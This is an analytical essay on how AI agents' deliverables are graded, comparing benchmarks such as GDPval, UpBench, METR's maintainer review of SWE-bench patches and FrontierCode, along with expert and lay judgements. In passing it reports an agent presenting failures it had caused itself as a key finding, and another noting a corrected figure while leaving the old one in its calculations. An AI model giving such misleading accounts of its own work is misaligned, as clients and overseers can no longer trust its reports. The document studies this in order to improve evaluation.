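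The choice of standard also changes how much time an agent appears to save. GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times as fast as the professionals, but someone has to check its work and redo what isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time as

T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R is the time for review, H is the time a professional needs to do the job and w is the model's win rate. With M at about 4.5 minutes, R at 109, H at 404 and w at 0.39, T is about 360 minutes. The agent then makes the work only 1.12 times as fast.

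This calculation assumes that the reviewer redoes everything that would be judged worse than a professional's version. If the reviewer kept all the usable work, w would be about 0.82, T would fall to about 186 minutes and the work would go more than twice as fast. Both calculations leave out the cost of serious mistakes the reviewer misses, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

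### Checking the contract

*UpBench* contains 322 simple, fixed-price jobs that real clients paid for on Upwork. Freelancers with top ratings turned each job post into 5 to 20 acceptance criteria. Their instructions were to make each criterion verifiable in a minute or two at most and to avoid words such as "professional" and "high-quality". The recommended examples include a limit of 90 to 120 words, while "Analysis is thorough and insightful" is given as an example of what not to write.

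The parts maker's list lacked a criterion requiring all forecasts to use the same definition of an electric vehicle. These rules make such a criterion hard to include, because checking ten sources for it would take much longer than two minutes.

A job is complete only if the deliverable passes every criterion marked "critical" or "important". Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of jobs at the first attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. The agents were basic and had no web access, so a better-equipped agent might have done much better. The all-or-nothing rule also lowers the scores. If each job has ten required criteria and an agent has an independent 85% chance of meeting each one, the agent will complete only about 20% of jobs. Failures probably cluster, which would raise the completion rate, but an agent with a low rate may still meet most of the criteria.

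The agents could apparently see the criteria they had to satisfy, since the published procedure supplies them along with the job. They had particular trouble with financial reports. Criteria about structuring these reports and updating their data made up 3.4% of all criteria but 7.5% of failures.

When a deliverable failed, the agent usually got a second try with the grader's comments on each criterion. Completion rose to 51.2% for Claude, 32.3% for Gemini and 33.5% for GPT-5, and roughly a fifth of the retried jobs passed. Nobody gave the agents a second try without comments, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempt alone. The comments also told the agent which criteria it had failed, and graders used the same criteria to judge the second try. A client who sends work back can raise new objections, including ones about taste or polish, which *UpBench* acknowledges its criteria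 do not fully capture.

The paper also works out when human feedback is worth paying for. It is worth it if the value of the job exceeds

V* = (extra cost) / (extra chance of success).

Claude's chance of success rose by about 11.5 percentage points, so feedback costing $10 would pay for itself on jobs worth more than about $87. The calculation treats a failed job as worth nothing. That is reasonable if the client rejects the work, but accepting bad work can cost the client far more than the fee, as it would if the parts maker built a factory based on a bad forecast.

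The main attraction of grading against a list of verifiable facts is that it should produce consistent verdicts. *UpBench* did not measure how often two graders agree, so the consistency of its verdicts remains an assumption.

GPT-5 took all three of the tests so far in 2025, with very different results:

| Benchmark | What counts as a pass | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Most graders think a reasonable client would accept it as matching a professional's version | 1.7% |
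| *UpBench* | It meets every critical and important criterion | 19.6% |
| GDPval | It beats a professional's version in a blind comparison | 39.0% |

The pass rule cannot explain all of this. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of design work that requires specialist software, and GPT-5 had different tools in each test. But the re-rating of GDPval's losses shows that changing the rule can move a score by 40 points on the same work.

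### An employer who knows the work

Epoch AI's tests, the Epoch Automation Reports, come closer to a real commission because Epoch AI needs this kind of work and knows how to do it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each received roughly the context a new employee would get, and their own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

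Working out what the employer wants is part of the test. GDPval's requests are much more explicit. When OpenAI cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items on which Epoch would judge an employee. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had handed it in.

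One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why the judge's knowledge matters. The model was asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on their tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when its own setup had caused them.

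The 22% was a real result, and checking the arithmetic would have revealed no error. The work would also have passed a criterion such as "reports the share of runs that failed". A reader would see the mistake only by realising that a model may have run out of room before it could answer. A client from outside the field could easily miss this and might be pleased with such a striking result. Epoch runs experiments like this itself, so it can judge the work, just as the doctor who needs an operation can judge whether it is necessary.

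Other objections have more to do with house style. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics and asked for a new one. The model produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Another client might have accepted the model's chart, especially without the designer's version to compare it with. An employer's standard can therefore be stricter than a reasonable client's, because the employer catches more errors and has preferences that other clients don't share.

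The finding that agents fell short on every task also depends on which tasks are in the test. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once agents can do them, the remaining tasks will always look too hard for agents. The sample is also small, with eleven tasks from one research organisation. Employers send back many first drafts by people too, and "rejected or revised" can mean anything from a five-minute correction to starting again.

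Newer models have not changed the overall verdict. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. The same month, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had passed 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index. Both results can be right, because a model could satisfy a reasonable client on many freelance projects and still fall short of what one employer expects in a specialised job.

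### Why 65% can mean nothing is finished

Hong and colleagues warn that a 65% rubric score does not necessarily mean the work is about two-thirds done, because the agents may have met the easier items. For example, the agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In GPT-6 Astra's pilot study, fixing the token limit would have meant rerunning part of the experiment and rewriting the main finding, however many other items the work had satisfied.

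Partial credit is still useful for tracking progress. An agent that improves from meeting 30% of the items on every task to 90% has become much better, but if the employer requires all of them, its acceptance rate remains zero. A small improvement can also produce a large jump in acceptances. In the earlier example with ten required criteria, raising the chance of meeting each one from 85% to 92% more than doubles the completion rate, from 20% to 43%. This could explain some of the sudden rises in the Remote Labor Index, if many deliverables had previously been just short of acceptable.

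Partial credit also depends heavily on what the rubric includes. In an audit project in DeliverBench, the benchmark of multi-stage projects by Liu and colleagues, all seven agents met the four criteria that dealt directly with a reviewer's comments, so they would all have received full marks if the rubric had included only those criteria. But only four agents passed a check on whether they had carried the changes through to the other files, and only one passed a check on whether a reader could trace the changes between files.

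A financial project contained a less visible error. The agent received new feedback correcting a planned payment from about 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. It put the right figure in a note about its changes but left the old one in the schedule used for the calculations. A client who read the note would have thought the problem was solved.

The seven agents averaged 75.8 out of 100 for completeness, but only 58.7 for correctness and 54.4 for usability. A rubric that mostly checks completeness will therefore make agents look better than one that also checks whether the recipient can use the work. In a forensic investigation, Claude Opus 5 scored 88.8 for the quality of its files and 100 for their consistency, but only 60 for acceptance of the whole package. It had not specified clearly enough what still depended on authorisation, or the steps between reviewing the documents and issuing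 them.

DeliverBench gives partial credit by adding up points across the criteria, but certain fatal faults reduce the project's final score to zero. Clients act similarly when they overlook several small flaws in a report but reject it over one wrong conclusion.

An automated judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, makes the individual decisions. Liu and colleagues tested it against experts on three final packages by another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna's decisions matched the experts' on 446 of 478 criteria, or 93.3%. On the criteria for package acceptance, they matched 92.45% of the time, which works out to 49 of 53.

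This is far above the 66% that GDPval's automated judge achieved, but the questions were much easier to agree on. Deciding whether a package meets one specified requirement leaves less room for opinion than deciding which of two reports is better, where even experts agreed only 71% of the time. The 92.45% is also a rate for individual criteria, not for verdicts on whole packages. Each package had about 18 criteria (53 across three projects), and a judge that made independent mistakes at this rate would get all 18 right only about a quarter of the time. One mistake barely affects an average score, but a mistake on an essential requirement can turn a rejection into an acceptance.

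The judge and the agent in this check were both OpenAI models. GDPval's judge had agreed less with experts on work by strong OpenAI models, so the high agreement here is reassuring. But the check covered only one of the seven agents, so it cannot show whether GPT-5.6 Luna judges work by Claude or Gemini equally accurately, and DeliverBench's ranking depends on that accuracy.

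## Code that passes its tests and is still refused: METR's study of maintainers

Programmers were grading work automatically long before anyone used a language model as a judge. They write tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. In open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, a person still usually decides whether to accept a change. Researchers can therefore compare test results with a human's decision on the same piece of work.

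A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. The project's maintainers, who are in charge of the code, can refuse the change, ask for revisions or merge it, which means adding it to the project. Merging is the open-source form of acceptance. Maintainers rarely pay for changes, but they have good reason to judge them carefully because they may have to look after the code for years.

SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding benchmarks, has 500 problems that human programmers had already solved in 12 open-source projects. As Epoch AI explains, the model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the human fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to that code). One group of tests, which the old code failed, checks whether the patch solves the problem. Another, which the old code passed, checks whether the patch has broken anything.

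In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. For this study, maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the tests and said whether they would merge them.

### Four maintainers, 296 patches

METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's problems, written by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

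METR asked the maintainers to review the patches as they normally would, on GitHub, where many projects handle pull requests. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They could probably guess in some cases, since AI code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember a patch from the project's history.

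Some of the conditions favoured the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files from their patches and told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, though real projects often require tests. But the maintainers' job was also harder because they didn't have the automated checks that usually run on a pull request. They had to rely on reading the code and on METR's word that it had passed a set of tests.

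Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any patch that had failed, and used the other 31 to check this. Those patches covered 27 problems, and the tests had rejected valid work on only one of them. METR did not choose the 31 at random, so the check is rough. OpenAI warns that tests can be too strict, because programmers write them to check one particular fix, and a different but equally sound solution may fail.

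### Refusing code that projects had already merged

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Some of their refusals of AI code must therefore also reflect the strictness or mood of the reviewer. The Remote Labor Index has no comparable figure for human work.

Many of the refused patches were close to mergeable. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to something they could merge, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or more. The Remote Labor Index's 94.4% agreement provides little evidence about such borderline cases.

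METR corrects for this noise by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the human one. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its corrected score is

34 / 68 = 50%.

A model whose patches did as well as the human ones would therefore score 100%. The test scores need no correction, because all the human patches pass the tests.

The calculation uses the formula for recovering the share of sound work, c = (A − f) / (s − f), with s = 0.68 and f = 0. Setting f to 0 assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should refuse. If they accepted 10% of such patches, the corrected score in the example would be (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%.

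It also assumes that maintainers are as likely to refuse a good AI patch as a good human one. That may be wrong, since the human patches had often already been through a round of review, and a maintainer who recognised one might have judged it more leniently. It also treats every human patch as good. If the maintainers caught real faults that their projects had missed the first time, 68% understates how often they accept sound work, and the correction raises the models' results too much.

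The sample is also small. With only 47 patches, the true human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected score in the example anywhere from 62% down to 42%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, so the corrected scores are less exact than they look, though the correction is still much better than treating every refusal as the agent's fault.

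### Fifty minutes by the tests, eight by the maintainers

Before the correction, the models' acceptance rates averaged 34.9 percentage points below their test scores. After it, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, while maintainers accepted its work on about 23%, or 33% after the correction. Maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the patches that passed the tests. Dividing this by 68% to correct it gives about 58%, so they would still refuse around 42% of these patches. METR describes this share as roughly half.

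The corrected gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect either unusually high project standards or an unusually strict reviewer.

METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model succeeds at half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

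| Model | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The last column seems to show that models barely improved at writing acceptable code after early 2025, even as their test results kept improving. But five models are too few to establish a trend, especially since they include both flagship and mid-range models. The benchmark's tasks also cover a narrow range of lengths, which makes the individual estimates uncertain.

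METR is similarly cautious about its main trend result. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than corrected acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and it was negative for scikit-learn. The study is good evidence that tests overstated how much of the models' work was ready to merge, but weak evidence that the overstatement was growing.

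This may help explain why AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down in METR's early 2025 study, even though the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Many of those solutions may have needed rewriting before a maintainer would accept them.

### Broken code and unwelcome code

The maintainers gave several reasons for refusing patches that had passed the tests. Some patches contained bugs or didn't solve the problem. Others solved it but broke something elsewhere in the project. Still others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

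Only the refusals for bugs and breakages show that incorrect code passed the tests. A patch refused for its style may still work. The 24.2-point gap therefore doesn't measure the share of faulty code that passed the tests, because it also includes refusals unrelated to correctness.

The mix of these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. With Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests worked and fell short only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, while GPT-5's code quality was well behind that of the Claude models.

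Maintainers' fussiness does not explain the whole gap. METR repeated the comparison, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The uncorrected gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about a third of it came from near misses. The rest remained under a standard that 85% of the human patches met.

Some matters of style also affect whether code will keep working. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a benchmark by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The task is to create one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, so the code would pass a test that checked only the output.

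But suppose a programmer later changes the function so that it saves warnings to a file. The first line of each long warning would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainers refuse the code because of this risk. The code has no error today, so whether it is acceptable depends on whether it also has to be safe to change. A client who wants a script to run once could reasonably accept it.

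METR does not claim that the agents could not have satisfied the maintainers. The agents had one attempt, whereas human contributors normally get comments and revise their work. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with quality and conventions. In *UpBench*, when agents retried failed jobs with a grader's comments, about a fifth of those jobs passed. A similar second round here would probably have made many of the near misses acceptable, but it would have taken more of the maintainers' time.

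### The same question for 2026 models

The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, and several generations have followed. The closest thing to an update is FrontierCode, whose first version appeared in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers wrote its tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and specified what they would require before merging a solution.

They divided these requirements into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser quality requirements. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all also earns points for the lesser requirements. FrontierCode grades partly with ordinary tests. It also runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail, and uses a language model to judge style. Another tool adapts the tests to details such as the agent's function names, to avoid penalising unusual but sound solutions.

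Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest of the 150 original tasks, at 13.4%. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks with more blockers, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. Anthropic reported an average of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 the next month. No patch can earn more than full marks, so at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's attempts must have cleared every blocker. That is much higher than the average of about 23% in METR's study before correction, even though these tasks were designed to be hard.

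The comparison is loose, though, because no maintainer looks at the finished patches. Lu and colleagues say that any pull request meeting the criteria would be approved, but maintainers wrote those criteria in advance, and METR's reviewers might well have found other problems. FrontierCode also reports no score for ordinary human contributors. Cognition's reference solutions differ from the code the projects merged in 80% of the newer tasks, so the merged code might not get full marks. Without a human baseline like METR's 68%, readers can't tell whether a score of 49.1% is far below what competent people would achieve or quite close to it.

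### Developers who merge their own agents' work

Projects accept much more agent-written code outside benchmarks. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects merged 83.8% of pull requests written with Claude Code, compared with 91.0% of those written by people. Of the merged agent requests, 54.9% were merged without revision, nearly the same as the 58.5% for people.

Merge rates differ widely between agents. For bug fixes, *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports that projects merged 81.6% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 42.9% of Devin's and 42.4% of GitHub Copilot's. But 21.8% of Copilot's requests were still open, and projects merged 54% of those they had decided on. Merge rates also vary with the type of work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) gives rates of 84% for changes to documentation and 55% for attempts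 to make code run faster, so an agent that mostly writes documentation will look better than one that takes on harder jobs.

A refusal does not always mean that the work was bad, either. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 refused pull requests and found a visible failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were refused for reasons to do with the project's workflow, and the rest had no recorded explanation. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that the submitter's characteristics were the main influence on the outcome of both human and AI pull requests.

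Who accepts the work may matter even more. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, looked at 2,019 public pull requests from developers who used Claude Code. The developers merged 95% of their requests themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical request was merged within half an hour. These developers were real clients in a way that METR's reviewers were not, because they had asked an agent for the work and then accepted it themselves. They were also far more lenient, although they chose their own tasks and could correct the agent along the way.

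Hua's main experiment shows how little such acceptance can reveal about a model. When the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. Access to the stronger model raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). After five ordinary model upgrades the same year, the share fell by 0.9 points, which was also not statistically significant.

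One explanation is that developers who already merge nearly everything have little room to merge more when the work improves. If they accept 97% of sound patches and 85% of flawed ones, a new model that raises the share of sound patches by 10 points would raise the acceptance rate by only 1.2 points. That change would be hard to distinguish from zero in Hua's data.

Hua favours another explanation, that developers mostly hand over work the older models could already do. Some evidence supports this. After the upgrades, new pull requests failed the projects' automated checks about as often as before, and regaining Fable 5 made no measurable difference to how often developers later undid a change. If Hua is right, the merge rate stayed flat because the work was no better. The two explanations could both be true, and they are hard to tell apart when the merge rate is above 90%.

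### After the merge

If maintainers and developers accept flawed code, someone may have to repair it later. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed pull requests from 2025 in popular projects for 30 days after the merge. They looked for later pull requests that fixed a fault in the merged change, and used human reviewers and a language model to confirm that the two were connected.

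Over the same period, 3.68% of merged agent requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Still, more than 96% of the accepted agent code went a month without a confirmed fix. About 70% of the fixes to agents' work came from the same agent, which suggests that developers often had the agent fix its own code.

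These rates are a lower limit on the number of flaws. Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, when people are most likely to notice an obvious fault. A defect that shows up only under unusual conditions could easily take more than a month to find. The count also leaves out repairs that developers made without opening another pull request.

Automated inspection finds problems sooner. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran SonarQube, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code, on merged bug fixes written by agents. Higher merge rates did not consistently go with cleaner code. Many of the problems were duplicated text or needless complexity, which make code harder to maintain. Bugs were less common, but SonarQube often put them in its most severe category.

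Other researchers have measured how long accepted lines last before anyone changes them. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that agents' lines were not changed sooner than human lines in the same projects. Other studies disagree. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways and showed that the result can depend on the method. But code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code whichever method they used.

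When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as separate evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that code from Devin, which works more independently, changed sooner. But a single edit can change hundreds of lines in one project. When they allowed for this, only three of the 22 analyses still found a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

A line of code can survive for years simply because nobody has looked at it closely, so even a reliable measure of survival would be an imperfect guide to correctness. While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition used an agent to audit its tasks, and the agent found a security vulnerability in code that a project had already merged. After human review, Cognition reported the vulnerability to the project's maintainer.

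## Expert and lay judges of the same work

Most clients hire someone because they lack a skill, and checking the result often takes the same skill. They are therefore less able to judge the work than maintainers, who can read the code that agents offer them, or Epoch AI, which runs the kind of experiments it grades. Researchers can find out how much this matters by showing the same work to experts and lay people, or by comparing lay verdicts with what experts have established.

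There is still little evidence of this kind for agents' finished work. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) had experts and non-experts rate agents' analyses of lung-cancer data. But there were only two experts, and their ratings of overall quality differed by 0.67 of a point on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of output they were judging. Three larger studies used shorter pieces of work: medical answers, legal advice and fiction.

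### Accurate and inaccurate medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients. The journal NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. Based on their judgments, 56% of the answers counted as high accuracy and 44% as low.

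In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions, with one answer to each. The answers came from a pool of 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. Participants were not told who had written them.

| Answer | Called valid | Trust (1–5) | Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | Would follow it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
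| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

The high-accuracy answers did significantly better than the doctors' on the first three measures, and the low-accuracy answers did about as well as the doctors'. The differences in willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance.

If calling an answer valid counts as accepting it, people accept 95% of accurate answers (s = 0.95) and 87% of inaccurate ones (f = 0.87). Each extra point of accuracy then adds only 0.08 of a point to the acceptance rate. People would accept about 91% of GPT-3's answers, and making every answer accurate would raise that only to 95%. A developer who trained a model on such verdicts would reward it little for being accurate.

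The doctors' answers scored poorly partly because readers found them harder to understand. Many look hastily written. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3's answer was that surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". A patient who saw only GPT-3's answer would have no particular reason to doubt it.

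The public may have been less gullible than these figures suggest, for two reasons. An answer that got one yes and three maybes counted as low accuracy, so the low-accuracy group included some answers that no physician had called wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians graded the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy, while three of the original four, who did know, rated the AI's answers much lower. Different people did the two gradings, so knowing the source may not be the only reason the results differed, but prejudice against AI may have put some sound answers in the low-accuracy group.

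People are better judges when they can compare two answers of very different quality. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator each compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about drug treatment. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time, but they disagreed about which answers contained factual errors. The beginner found errors in 32 of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39. With only one person at each level, these counts are weak evidence about the effect of experience. The results do suggest that picking the better of two answers is easier than finding what is wrong with one, and a client usually has only one deliverable to look at.

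### Legal advice

For *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) wrote 18 short problems in UK traffic, planning and property law. GPT-4o and three specialist lawyers supplied paragraph-length advice on them. Lay UK residents read all 18 problems, half with a lawyer's advice and half with the AI's, and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

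Fifty people who did not know the source gave the AI's advice an average rating of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A new group of 78 also rated the AI's advice higher, but by a smaller margin, 7.08 to 6.82. Another 50 people, who did know the source, rated the AI's advice 7.42 and the lawyers' 7.30, a difference too small to be conclusive. In a last experiment, 110 people guessed who had written each piece. Given one of each, a typical participant would have correctly identified the lawyer's about 59% of the time.

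A gap of a quarter to half a point would seldom change a decision to accept advice, since people were fairly willing to act on both the AI's and the lawyers'. More importantly, nobody checked whether the advice was correct, so the study cannot show that participants were wrong to prefer the AI's. The lawyers also worked unpaid, and lawyers rarely give advice in a single paragraph.

One of the problems shows what a lay reader could miss. Someone's father had a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated that name and explained what the section supposedly prohibits. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explained a different offence. GPT-4o's answer looks more responsive to a reader who doesn't know the statutes, because it uses the reader's own words.

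Examiners in Poland found the same combination of good form and bad law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had several AI models sit the qualifying exam for the country's National Board of Appeal. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions in the written test, and some cited statutes that do not exist. But the examiners thought the models' style and language, which a client could judge without help, were exceptionally good.

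### Fiction before and after fine-tuning

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task with the same instructions and sample passages. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged unlabelled pairs, each with one human and one AI passage about the same events. No writer judged their own work. The judges chose the better-written passage and, with the author's original for comparison, the one closer to its style.

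The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors, training it further on that author's complete works. The table shows how often readers chose the AI's passage. The figures for prompting alone are calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Question | AI version | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better written | Prompted | 27% | 57% |
| Better written | Fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |
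| Closer to the author's style | Prompted | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style | Fine-tuned | 74% | 80% |

Fine-tuning the AI narrowed the gap between trained and general readers on writing quality from about 30 points to 12. It improved trained readers' opinion of the AI's writing far more than that of general readers, who had liked it from the start.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report results from the same project with 131 lay judges, counting majority verdicts instead of individual votes. Trained readers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs and lay readers in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 points. After fine-tuning, the gap was 6.7 points and no longer statistically significant. Majority voting magnifies any lean in the individual votes, which helps explain why the first gap is so wide. The larger sample is the better guide to what remained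 after fine-tuning, and it still showed a clear difference between the groups.

The experiment compared GPT-4o with talented students imitating other writers, so beating them does not mean that it wrote as well as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The passages were also 450 words long, too short to need a plot.

### Matters of fact and matters of taste

Lay readers can be wrong about facts. A patient who believes that lung reduction surgery will clear air trapped under the skin is mistaken, even if they like the answer. But preferring a plain passage to a dense one is not a mistake, and if the passage is for that reader, their opinion is the one that counts. A trained writer's objection is at most advice.

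According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay judges tended to reward writing that was clear and easy to follow, while experts wrote longer explanations of their choices and paid more attention to narrative voice, imagery and what the text revealed about a character. One lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. The complaint is fair from someone who wants an easy read, but if the brief asks for Wallace's style, long sentences are part of the job, and whether the passage has them is closer to a question of fact.

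The general readers were at first little help on that question. They split almost evenly between the prompted AI passages and the human ones, even with the original to compare against, while trained readers chose the human version about 71% of the time.

General readers also agreed very little with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 on writing quality before fine-tuning and 0.12 after it, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 for the trained readers. Some of this disagreement must come from careless reading, but people also have different tastes. One client's acceptance of a story is therefore good evidence of what that client wants, but weak evidence of what other clients want. Expertise matters again when a publisher accepts a manuscript, because the publisher has to guess what other people will like.

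Taste can also depend on who people think made the work. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), thousands of people judged 50 pictures, some of them AI-made. They could not reliably tell which pictures were AI-made. Depending on the picture, people were 5.3 to 38.1 percentage points more likely to think it was human-made if it was their favourite. Liking a picture may have led them to believe a person made it, or the belief may have come first. In either case, a client who learns that an agent made a design might like it less without seeing any new fault in it.

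Many questions that sound factual depend a good deal on taste, even for experts. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts judging AI research reports gave the same label only 55% of the time, because they had different ideas of what makes an answer good. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found similar disagreement among mental-health experts rating AI responses. The most lenient expert gave an average score of 4.19 out of 5, and the strictest gave 3.64. These differences were consistent and reflected different views of good care, so averaging such scores produces a standard that none of the experts holds.

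Experts are sometimes more lenient than outsiders. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, specialists in inflammatory bowel disease gave human and ChatGPT answers an average of 4.32 out of 5, while clinicians from outside the specialty gave them 3.95. An expert can recognise that an answer is correct when an outsider would doubt it. Lay judges can therefore reject good work as well as accept bad work.

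The parts maker's directors are the best judges of whether the summary of the electric vehicle report is clear and answers their question, but they are poor judges of whether the report's forecasts are compatible. A single verdict on the whole report mixes these two judgments, and a client who is satisfied with the summary can easily accept the forecasts without checking them.

### Length, fluency and confidence

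Longer answers often get better ratings. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that AI answers tend to be longer than physicians' and that patients often appreciated the extra detail. Experts may respond similarly. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists compared an AI reply of about 290 words with a human one of about 55. Their median rating for comprehensiveness was 5 for the AI's reply and 2 for the human's, and they also rated the AI's as more accurate. A reply five times as long can cover more, so this one pair doesn't show whether the higher ratings were due to length or content.

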